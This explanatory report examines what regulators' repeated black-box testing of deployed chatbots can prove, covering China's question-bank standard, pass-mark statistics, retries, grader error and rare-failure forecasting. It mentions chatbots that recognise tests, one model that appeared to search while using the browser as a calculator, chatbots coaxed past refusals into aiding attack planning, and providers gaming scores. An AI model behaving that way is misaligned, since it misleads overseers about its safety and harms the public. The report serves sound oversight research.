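# Regulators' repeated testing of deployed generative AI as evidence of safety

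## What regulator-run testing is, and what a pass is meant to show

Regulator-run testing of generative AI is a form of supervision in which a public authority sends questions to an AI service that is already open to the public, judges the answers against a rule, and repeats the test later. A generative model is a program that produces text, images, audio or code in response to a request, called a prompt. The provider is the company that offers the model and can change it. In most of these tests, the authority has only a customer's access to the service. This is usually called black-box testing, because the tester sees neither the model's internals nor the provider's records.

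The method is cheap, needs little cooperation from the provider, and tests the product people actually get. It is harder to say what a good score proves, and a minister and a parent may understand "passed" quite differently.

### One round, step by step

A round is one run of a test on one date. Before the first round, the regulator has to choose a harm and turn it into a rule that a single answer can break. A regulator worried about chatbots giving dangerous advice on medicines could use the rule "the service must not recommend more than the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller", but "the service must be safe" would be too vague. Some of what providers promise can't be tested this way. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) examined 56 documented safety claims and found that prompting could test only 29 of them. Many of the others concerned internal mechanisms,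 isolated components or evaluations that an outsider cannot reproduce.

Next the regulator writes a test list, a set of prompts with rules for judging the answers (called a "question bank" in China's standard). Coverage is how well that list represents the harms, users, languages and product versions that matter in use. SORRY-Bench, a public set of harmful requests, touched only 17 of the 29 testable claims. The accurate entry for the other 12 is "not covered" rather than "tested, no failure found", but a single overall score does not show this difference.

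The regulator then sends the prompts to the live service, and the access route can affect the results. When Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported errors by Google's Gemini models, Google replied that the testers had reached out-of-date models through a developer channel unlike ordinary use. Full Fact had sampled several models that way because it could not tell which version the apps were serving. Google added that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims, but by then the company knew the questions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) also found, for one family of models, that results varied with the access route and the search settings. Testing through an ordinary user account avoids this dispute, and an anonymous account also stops the provider from treating the tester as a special customer. The European Union's general law on product checks,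 *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), already allows inspectors to acquire product samples under a cover identity.

A person, a keyword filter or another model must grade the answers, and automatic graders make many mistakes. In the experiments in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, software flagged 312 cases in which changing a prompt seemed to turn a refusal into compliance. Closer validation found that only 19 of them both kept the harmful intent and drew real help from the model. If a regulator published raw automatic grades of that quality, most of the faults it attributed to providers would not be real.

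The failure rate is the share of answers that break the rule across a stated population of prompts. The regulator declares the service compliant if its score is at or above the pass mark. A pass mark of 95% on the dosing test would allow up to one dangerous answer in twenty, so the right pass mark depends on the harm and cannot be set by testing convention.

The regulator then decides whether to act. The European Union regulation gives a fair picture of the options for products in general. The authority can require the company to bring the product into compliance, warn users, or withdraw or recall the product. If the company does nothing, the authority must itself take the product off the market or restrict its sale.

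Some weeks or months later the regulator returns with a changed list, partly to check the repair. Two projects outside government, both concerned with accuracy more than safety, illustrate the choice between repeating questions and writing new ones. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They graded the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, and consistency over time was one of the criteria. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six chatbots for 14 days in February 2026, using 150 new questions a day written from that day's BBC reporting. When the questions stay the same, a change in the score comes from either a change in the service or chance, but a provider can learn the questions. New questions prevent that, though a lower score may then only mean that the questions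 got harder.

### Why generative models make this difficult

A chatbot accepts any sentence in any language, so every test list covers only a small sample of the possible inputs. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, point to the "nearly limitless" number of potentially harmful inputs and conclude that nobody can protect comprehensively against the risks ahead of time.

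A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found that answers flipped between refusal and compliance at a mean rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, the most stable setting, and 19.4% at temperature 1. Asking only once put 7.6% of prompts in the wrong class. Two regulators could therefore test the same model in the same week and honestly report opposite results.

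Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, measured how much a safety test misses when it tries each prompt only a few times. Broadwater first gave about 225 risky prompts to GPT-4o and three open-weight models, three times each at temperature 0, and 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs showed no failures. When the prompts were repeated up to 100 times each, failures appeared on prompts that had looked safe, even at temperature 0. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled only after some 20 to 50 repetitions, and failure rates differed by up to a factor of two between models with similar benchmark scores. These models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current services, but the reason for repeating prompts still does.

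Providers update deployed systems between numbered releases without telling the public, as *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* points out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that even a correct audit conclusion may become misleading "within days or weeks". A regulator that tests with a list of prompts is measuring a model's behaviour, and Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, expect findings about behaviour to go out of date faster than findings about the company's governance.

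### Three claims behind one word

At a minimum, a pass means that the service met the test's requirements on the date it was tested. If the grading was sound, the test record is enough to establish this. The result is useful because it shows that the provider can meet the rule and gives later rounds of testing a baseline.

A more ambitious reading of a pass is that the failure rate in ordinary use lies below some figure. Supporting that claim takes enough prompts, and those prompts must resemble real use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats these as separate conditions and shows that having enough prompts cannot make up for unrepresentative ones. A clean result on the test prompts puts no upper limit on harm in real use unless the tester has some reason to think the two are alike. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real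 user queries and found that prompts within the sets were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real queries. This is unsurprising, since the sets are meant to resemble attacks, and Kaur had no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. But it means that results on these sets cannot establish a failure rate for ordinary use. Averages can also hide differences between groups of users. In the Stanford HAI test, the chatbots' mean accuracy was 79.3% on the Hindi questions and between 88.9% and 91.3% on the other five regional sets, so a good overall figure was a poor guide to the service Hindi speakers received.

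The third reading is that the service resists people who try to misuse it. Now the user chooses the prompts, and keeps looking until one works. An average failure rate is nearly beside the point, because a determined person can retry. Kaur's remaining condition applies here: robustness has to extend beyond the listed prompts, since a model may have learned to refuse a particular wording and nothing more. An adversarial test, in which the tester actively tries to make the safeguards fail, comes closer to the question. (Safeguards are the measures meant to stop harmful output, such as trained refusal, filters and account suspension.)

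When an expert sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each in light of the last answer, Kaur counts them as a single trial. That trial's value as evidence depends on how well the attack separates weak services from strong ones. If the attack would break 90% of weak services and 10% of strong ones, its failure multiplies the odds that the service is strong by nine. If it would break 90% of both, its failure is no evidence either way, however impressive the attack looks.

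### Why one failure and one clean sheet prove different things

If a regulator tests the earlier painkiller rule with 520 prompts and the chatbot recommends twice the maximum dose in one answer, a pharmacist can confirm the error. That one answer disproves the claim that the service never gives dangerous doses, however many other answers are good. The regulator can send the provider the prompt and the answer and ask for a repair. Proving a breach of law may take more than proving a fault. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the new EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material covers systems with another purpose only where such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and adequate safeguards are missing.

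Now suppose that all 520 answers are fine. If the true failure rate is *p* and the prompts are independent draws from the population of interest, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^520. A service that fails once in a thousand answers would show no failures 59% of the time. One that fails at a rate of 0.57%, or about one in 174, would still do so 5% of the time. The regulator can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on prompts like these is below 0.57%. If people ask a million such questions a year, that result is compatible with up to about 5,700 dangerous answers.

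Even this bound is too optimistic if the prompts are rewordings of a few templates, because answers to similar prompts tend to fail together. If each template has 25 variants and their results have a mild correlation of 0.1, the standard correction that Kaur cites reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 150 independent ones.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in 1970 that testing software can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) applies this to AI systems, on the ground that no finite list of passed tests covers every input.

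A failure outweighs a pass as evidence on whether a service never fails, but not always as evidence on how often it fails. If a regulator is deciding whether a service fails 1% or 0.5% of the time, it should expect about five failures in 520 answers at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. By Kaur's figures, finding no failures shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Finding one failure also shifts them towards the lower rate, by a factor of about seven, because both rates predict more than one. A pass is therefore good evidence against common failures, but it is poor evidence about rare ones. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, finding no failures shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, and finding one shifts them towards the higher rate by a factor of 1.5.

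### Audit, conformity assessment and market surveillance

An independent audit is broader than a test. Mökander and colleagues describe an auditor as methodically collecting and weighing evidence about an organisation, then reporting the findings to the people concerned. They expect the auditor to be independent of the company. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors of leading AI companies to have deep access to non-public information, partly because a company may use some dangerous systems only in-house, where outsiders cannot prompt them.

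Conformity assessment is the legal procedure for showing that a product meets set requirements before it goes on sale. In the EU AI Act definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the term applies to the requirements for high-risk systems.

In market surveillance, public authorities check products already on sale, through documents and samples, and act on what they find. Regulator-run testing of a live chatbot can be part of this where the law provides for it.

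Ten cases bear on what a pass can prove, each on a different part of the question:

- China's question banks: what can a sample of questions and a pass mark establish about a service?
- Forecasts of rare failures by the AI company Anthropic: how much testing would be enough when failures are very uncommon?
- The Dutch regulator's test of voting advice: which users and situations does a test list represent?
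- Rewritten benchmarks: does a good score survive new questions?
- The US watchdog's covert tests of four chatbots, all of which supplied information for hypothetical attacks despite safety refusals, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026): do safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them?
- Volkswagen's cars and some language models: what is a score worth if the product can recognise a test?
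- A bias audit repeated over 13 months: how long does a result stay valid?
- The EU's conformity assessment for high-risk AI: where do test results fit in a legal procedure before sale?
- European Commission evaluations and the yearly audit of ChatGPT: what can outsiders check after release?
- A review of Anthropic's risk report by the evaluation group METR: what does internal evidence add to answers from the public product?

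## China's question banks: sampling and pass marks

China's national standard for generative AI services offered to the public, GB/T 45654-2025, sets numerical requirements for almost every step of such a test. The standard (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks and treats an answer as acceptable if it contains none of them. Eight come under "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion of state power and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The remaining 14 cover commercial wrongs such as leaking trade secrets, harm to individuals (for instance, to their health, reputation or privacy), and wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

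### The test on paper

The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, covering every language and type of output the service offers. Each of the 17 risks under socialist values and discrimination needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. The provider must update the bank at least once a month, though the standard sets no minimum number of new questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the model's answers by hand. They also draw at least 1,000 for an automatic check, which uses keyword lists or a classification model (software that sorts text into categories). To pass each check, the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of the questions.

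Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and customs. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

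The minimum numbers of questions for the 31 risks add up to 1,130, so a provider with a bank of 2,000 can choose the subjects of the other 870. It can raise its score by choosing subjects that its model already handles well.

The 90% applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering. The standard separately requires providers to screen what users type and to employ people who monitor the service, so the public may see bad answers less often than the model produces them. A regulator who tests through an ordinary account measures the model and its filters together, so it should not expect to match the provider's figure.

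The 90% requirement is in the main text, but the bank sizes and the refusal marks are in an appendix headed "for reference". The standard is also only a recommended one. Bit Wise, in *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, explained that the May 2024 draft was not legally binding but might become so in practice. (Bit Wise is a pseudonymous writer for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.)

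Most of the test comes from TC260-003, National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (February 2024). That document set the same minimum bank sizes and pass marks but required three checks of 1,000 questions each, done by hand, by keyword and by classification model. It also included a passage instructing providers to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself, or help someone write malware or make biological weapons. The 2024 draft of the national standard dropped that passage, as Bit Wise noted, and the final version does not name those dangers among its 31 risks.

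### Who asks the questions

Providers write the questions for the standard's tests, draw the samples and grade the answers themselves. They could hire an outside agency, but industry insiders said in 2024 that almost nobody did, according to Bit Wise. The providers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek also helped draft the standard.

Rules from July 2023 require any generative service that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reconstructs the filing procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The company submits its self-assessment, blocked keywords and test questions, and opens accounts through which the provincial office can question the model before launch. If officials dislike the answers,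 the company retunes the model and the officials test it again, sometimes for several rounds. The lawyers gave conflicting accounts of who did the testing. Some thought provincial offices did it, others that those offices only forwarded the papers to Beijing, and some had heard that outside agencies did it.

One of the lawyers pointed out that a company cannot really fail this procedure, because it can always adjust the model and try again. The government publishes only the successful filings. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that one company's model did not pass the first round for reasons the company did not understand, then passed later after some guesswork. Such a company may have fixed the fault or may have happened on a version that officials liked, and the public list of filed services does not show which.

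Scholars disagree about how much power the authorities exercise here. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that, according to lawyers, many firms now merely register their assessments with local offices. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who writes that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. A filing is stronger evidence if Sheehan is right, because officials will have asked their own questions and been satisfied, whereas on Zhang's account it may be little more than the provider's report on itself.

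Officials seem to ask for more than the written minimum. According to Bit Wise, NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, said that provincial offices often wanted higher scores. It advised clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. NetEase has an interest in making compliance sound hard. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, put the requirement in July 2024 at 20,000 to 70,000 questions. The two figures are far apart, so the real demand probably varied by province and by month.

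The number of filings has grown quickly. In 2024, when fewer than 200 models had filed, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the administration was struggling to keep up. The total was 748 services at the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026) and 1,245 by 31 October 2026 (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). By then, another 955 applications that run on someone else's filed model had registered through a separate local procedure. Careful testing in several rounds takes considerable resources at that scale.

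What happens after launch is less clear. Bit Wise's sources suggested in 2024 that officials stayed in contact with providers once a model was online. In April 2026 the administration began a national campaign against abuses in AI applications, and Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) describes some of the methods. Beijing's office combined providers' own checks with routine patrols and technical screening. Guangdong's used technical inspections and human review. In Zhejiang, the corrections included frequent regression tests, which repeat earlier questions after a change to see whether anything has got worse. Yangcheng Pai's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) reported that by September officials had also pressed the makers of four leading chatbots, Doubao, Yuanbao, Qianwen and Wenxin, to check their own services for content harmful to minors. Xinhua's account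 contains no scores, sample sizes or pass marks, so outsiders cannot use these checks to judge a particular service.

The police inspect filed models too. National Business Daily's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026) reports the year's findings, which the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security described in December 2026. The bureau found that most operators still concentrated on reducing wrong output from their models and had no verifiable control over how people used the models' output and data. It called filing an entry procedure, not proof of safety. It also warned that companies building on another firm's filed model must complete their own assessment.

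### How much luck is in a 90% score

Suppose that a fraction *q* of a model's answers are unacceptable, that the 1,000 draws are independent, and that the grader makes no mistakes. The model passes one check if it gives at most 100 unacceptable answers. The probability of passing is the sum of C(1000, *k*) *q*^*k* (1 − *q*)^(1000 − *k*) for *k* from 0 to 100, where C(1000, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from 1,000. If *q* is 10%, the number of unacceptable answers has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so chance alone commonly moves the score by a percentage point either way.

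| True share of acceptable answers | Passes one check | Passes both checks | Passes one check at least once in five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | under 0.1% | 13% |
| 89% | 17% | 3% | 60% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% | 98% |
| 91% | 88% | 77% | over 99% |
| 92% | 99% | 98% | over 99% |

A single check distinguishes a service with a true pass rate of 88% from one at 92% very well, but between 89% and 91% the outcome depends heavily on which questions come up. Requiring a service to pass two checks makes the test stricter. TC260-003 was stricter still because it required three, and a service at exactly 90% would have passed all of them about 15% of the time.

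The same applies to the refusal pass marks, which use smaller samples. A model that would refuse 95% of all the questions it should refuse has a 57% chance of passing a 300-question test, and one that would refuse 97% has a 98% chance. That difference would justify NetEase's advice to aim for 97% even if no official had asked for it.

A score of 90% is therefore weak evidence that the true rate is at least 90%. To limit the chance of passing a service whose true rate is 90% to about 5%, the regulator has to set the pass mark for a single check at 91.6%, or 916 acceptable answers in 1,000. It will then fail some services whose true rate is above 90%. Only a larger sample would reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

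Treating the draws as independent works well when the bank is very large. If the bank holds exactly 2,000 questions, a draw of 1,000 without repeats covers half of it. If the model also gives the same answer to a question each time, the result depends less on chance, and a service that handles 89% of the bank acceptably passes one check about 9% of the time, rather than the 17% calculated for independent draws. The added certainty applies only to those 2,000 questions, and random sampling cannot correct for a poorly chosen bank.

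### Trying again until the service passes

A provider with an unchanged 89% service has a 17% chance of passing one check. With five fresh draws, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.83^5, or about 60%. If it must pass both checks in the same attempt, its chance over five attempts is about 13%, still more than four times its chance in a single attempt. The standard's test method does not require a provider to report the draws before the successful one.

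The filing procedure is meant to improve the model, and the company usually changes it between rounds. But a company may make a change that has no effect and still pass the next round by chance, on a new draw of questions. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies to bypass the 2,000-question Chinese* cites a Wall Street Journal report that agencies have emerged to prepare chatbots for the official test. Training on questions like the examiner's is a separate reason to doubt the score.

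The simplest remedy is to publish the number of attempts. A better one is a sequential test, which keeps a running tally across attempts and stays valid however often the regulator checks it. The idea comes from the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. Suppose the regulator wants to reject services that answer acceptably 90% of the time or less, and expects a good service to reach about 93%. The tally starts at 1. Each acceptable answer multiplies it by 0.93/0.90, or about 1.033, and each violation multiplies it by 0.07/0.10, or 0.7. The service passes if the tally reaches 20.

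For a service at exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.033 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 1, so the tally does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to at most one in twenty. The same limit holds for any worse service. The regulator can stop after 300 questions, return next month with new ones drawn in the same way, and continue from the old tally without weakening the guarantee. A service at 95% needs about 225 questions on average to pass.

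If the tally restarted at every retry, a provider could again pass by trying until it got lucky. A fresh start is fair, though, if the provider has really changed the model. The regulator can allow one by doubling the target for each new version, from 40 for the first to 80 for the second, 160 for the third and so on. The chance of a wrongful pass is then at most 1/40 for the first version, 1/80 for the second and so on, so the total never exceeds one in twenty, however many versions are tested. Each doubling adds only about 50 questions for a 95% service.

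### Mistakes in grading

All these figures assume perfect grading. If the grader misses a quarter of the violations, a service with 12% unacceptable answers appears to have 9%, and its chance of passing one check rises from 3% to about 88%. A larger sample makes the service even more likely to pass, because the apparent rate is low enough to pass and a larger sample measures that rate more precisely.

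Grading errors can also cause good services to fail. If a keyword filter wrongly flags 3% of acceptable answers, perhaps because a history question contains a banned name, a service that answers acceptably 92% of the time will appear to do so only 89.2% of the time. Its chance of passing falls from 99% to about 23%.

The two checks in the standard give some protection here, since a service that human graders have failed cannot pass just because the filter is lenient. They give less protection when both graders miss the same problems. According to the standard, providers generally use classification models both to filter training data and to assess answers. If a provider uses the same model for both, the model will tend to miss the same kinds of content in the answers that it missed in the data.

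A regulator can measure grader error by having experts regrade a random sample of the answers, including those the first grader accepted. If the grader misses a share *m* of violations and wrongly flags a share *f* of acceptable answers, the true violation rate is (observed rate − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*). With an observed rate of 9%, *m* at 25% and *f* at zero, the formula gives the true rate of 12%. But *m* is hard to estimate well. In this example the 910 accepted answers include about 30 violations, so regrading 100 of them would find only about three, too few to tell a miss rate of 25% from one of 15%.

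Even perfect grading reflects the choices of whoever wrote the rules. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined a set of sample questions partly written by a key body in the drafting of the standard, and sold by their makers as a supplement to it. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a possible threat to national unity. When the project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, those from Zhipu and DeepSeek made general statements about the government's work for ethnic cultures and named no programme. A grader could reasonably mark such a reply as free of all the political risks, but would also have to judge whether it counts as a refusal, and the over-refusal score depends on that judgement. A good part of the score therefore doesn't measure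 whether a model is unlikely to hurt the user, which is what a foreign buyer might take "safe" to mean.

### What one overall mark hides

If 50 of the 2,000 questions in a bank cover a particular risk, a draw of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A service could give unacceptable answers to every question on four such risks, answer everything else well, and still score about 90%, passing any one check slightly more than half the time.

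Failures are even easier to miss for risks with fewer questions. Harm to a person's physical or mental health is one of the 14 risks that need only 20 questions, of which about ten would be drawn. A chatbot that gave dangerous advice in all ten answers would lose only one percentage point. Ten good answers would not be reassuring either, because they rule out only failure rates above 26%, with 95% confidence. If 25 questions were drawn for a risk and the chatbot failed none, the limit would be 11%.

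Stratified sampling deals with part of this. The tester divides the bank by risk and draws a fixed number of questions from each part, so that no risk is left out by chance. Used alone, however, it still allows high scores on some risks to offset failures on others. If the tester draws exactly 25 questions from each 50-question risk, the service that fails four risks completely will score exactly 90% and pass every time.

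The regulator therefore also needs a pass mark for each risk, but setting every mark at 90% would be a mistake with samples this small. With 32 questions per risk, or 992 in all, a service that gives 95% acceptable answers on every risk would meet all 31 marks only about 9% of the time, because it could miss any one of them by chance. With 200 questions per risk, it would meet them all about 96% of the time, but that means grading 6,200 answers.

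A lower floor catches gross failures without the extra grading. The regulator could keep the overall mark of 90% and add a floor of 75% for each risk, which allows at most eight bad answers in 32. The 95% service would meet every floor more than 99.9% of the time. A service that gave bad answers to half the questions on any one risk would fail the test more than 99% of the time. The regulator would grade about as many answers as it does now for one check, but providers would need to write at least 32 questions for the smaller risks instead of 20.

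Publishing the results by risk would also help users, since a hospital and a school worry about different risks. China already has experience with graded results. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025, placing one at controllable risk, three at low, nine at medium and two at high. But the institute has kept most of its reported results anonymous, so users cannot use those results to choose a service.

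### What the standard gets right

Most of these faults can be repaired because the standard is specific enough for an outsider to calculate with. The 2023 rules behind it call for "effective measures" to improve accuracy and reliability, and a provider and an official could disagree about what that requires. A second team can, however, repeat a count of unacceptable answers to a stored list of questions. The filing procedure also gives the authorities the provider's question set, so they can see whether the questions are easy. TC260-003 went further and required the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal review to sign an in-house assessment.

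The test is also good at keeping out bad services. A service with 85% acceptable answers would pass a single check less than once in 100,000 attempts, so even many retries would not help it. A provider that wants to pass everything in one attempt has to aim well above the pass marks, because a service exactly at all four (both 90% checks and both refusal marks) would have only about a 9% chance.

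The bank of questions that a model should answer may be the best idea in the standard. A chatbot that refused everything would produce no harmful content and would score 100% on the questions it should decline, but it would fail because it would also refuse every question about geography or folk customs. Any regulator that rewards safe answers needs a similar test, or providers will learn that refusing everything is the easiest way to comply. The 5% limit on refusals is stricter than it looks when the questions are on subjects that Chinese providers have good reason to avoid.

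The standard also requires providers to reassess safety in-house after each important update, because a score applies to only one version of a model. An assessor checks that a record exists for each of these updates. Nobody has settled what makes an update important, a gap that Bit Wise found in the 2024 draft, and a provider under pressure to ship will be tempted to call most of its updates minor. Officials could close much of that gap by asking for the full list of updates along with the assessment records, and checking those the provider decided not to test.

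## Anthropic's forecasts of rare failures: how much testing would be enough

If a service passes all of *n* independent tests, a regulator can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate, *p*, is below about 3/*n*. This generalizes the calculation behind the 520 painkiller questions. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* to 5% and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

Suppose a regulator runs 3,000 tests and finds no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.1%, so a service with 10 million relevant conversations a day could still have up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, but 3,000 tests are too few to show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million tests without a failure. Even a perfect score on the 1,000-question draw in China's standard would only put the bound at 0.3%.

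Requiring zero failures would also reject some good services. A service that fails once in 10,000 answers, ten times better than the 0.1% target, would show at least one failure in 26% of 3,000-question tests. The regulator can get the same 0.1% bound by asking about 4,750 questions and allowing one failure, and this service would then pass about 92% of the time. The regulator can also combine results across rounds, so ten rounds of 3,000 new questions with no failures support a bound of 0.01%, as long as the provider has not changed the model in between.

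### Do the tests resemble real use?

The bound applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. Suppose that 1% of real conversations are of a kind the test list leaves out, such as long exchanges with a distressed user, and that the service fails in 5% of those conversations. At 10 million conversations a day, that would be 5,000 failures a day, and no number of tests from the same list would reveal them.

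OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has measured how far off the forecasts from a realistic test can be. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, cut past ChatGPT conversations off at a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They then compared the failure rates in these replies with the rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst forecast for the model GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The simulation predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, but after release it did so in 35.2.

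The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated system and the live one, and less from changes in what users asked. A regulator that tests the live service avoids that problem but has no private conversations to draw on. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. To allow a similar margin for its choice of prompts, a regulator would have to raise a bound of 0.1% to about 1.1%. The forecast errors were much larger for failures involving agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools.

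### The older argument about aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots existed, because critical systems in civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated how much confidence a period without failure should give an observer who starts with no opinion about the program. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance of running another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give a 50% chance of getting through the next thousand, and a 50% chance of getting through a billion hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing.

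In the simplest version of their model, a favourable prior belief counts as *b* extra clean hours, so the chance of *t* more clean hours after *t*₀ clean hours of testing becomes (*b* + *t*₀)/(*b* + *t*₀ + *t*). An observer who has tested for 1,000 hours without a failure and wants even odds of a million more clean hours must have started with a prior belief equivalent to 999,000 hours. Almost all of the final confidence then comes from the prior belief rather than the test.

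Such a belief needs its own evidence. A developer's record is one source, but Littlewood and Strigini calculated that after *n* successes in *n* projects, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten safe models in a row would give 92%, and only if the eleventh were similar to them. Proofs, simple designs and small changes to trusted products can also help. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining these sources would justify somewhat stronger claims, but not nearly strong enough to meet the most demanding requirements. Large language models are neither simple nor fully specified, so their makers can rely on these sources less than aircraft engineers could.

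Butler and Finelli expressed the same difficulty in years in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that a tester would wait about 1.1 million years to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. The one exception they allowed was a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested on them quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the testing time falls to 16 days.

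Chatbots are closer to this exception than to a flight-control computer. With the provider's cooperation, a regulator could put 30 million prompts to 1,000 copies of a model in three or four days, at ten seconds a prompt, but a person or a program would still have to judge every answer. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and wrote that the doubt now concerned the test equipment and the means of judging the output. They also objected to being credited with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

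### Forecasting from near misses

A count of passes and failures ignores how close each answer came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, instead estimates the probability that the model gives a bad answer to each test prompt. This is the prompt's elicitation probability. Two prompts may both get a refusal when tested, even though one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting dangerous instructions and the other a one-in-a-billion chance.

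To make a forecast, the tester first converts each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. The tester then fits a straight line, log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, to the ten highest scores, where *S*(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line at the top of the range. Finally, the tester extends the line to forecast the worst of *n* prompts, whose score should be near the one that a share 1/*n* of prompts exceeds. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, where *a* is negative, and converting back gives the forecast probability, exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*))).

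In practice, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent of the worst probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10^−8 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−6, so the factor is three-quarters. The forecast continues like this:

| Number of prompts | Forecast chance of a bad answer to the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
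| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 |

A thousand prompts asked once each would almost certainly have produced a clean sheet here, and the forecast would still have warned the provider.

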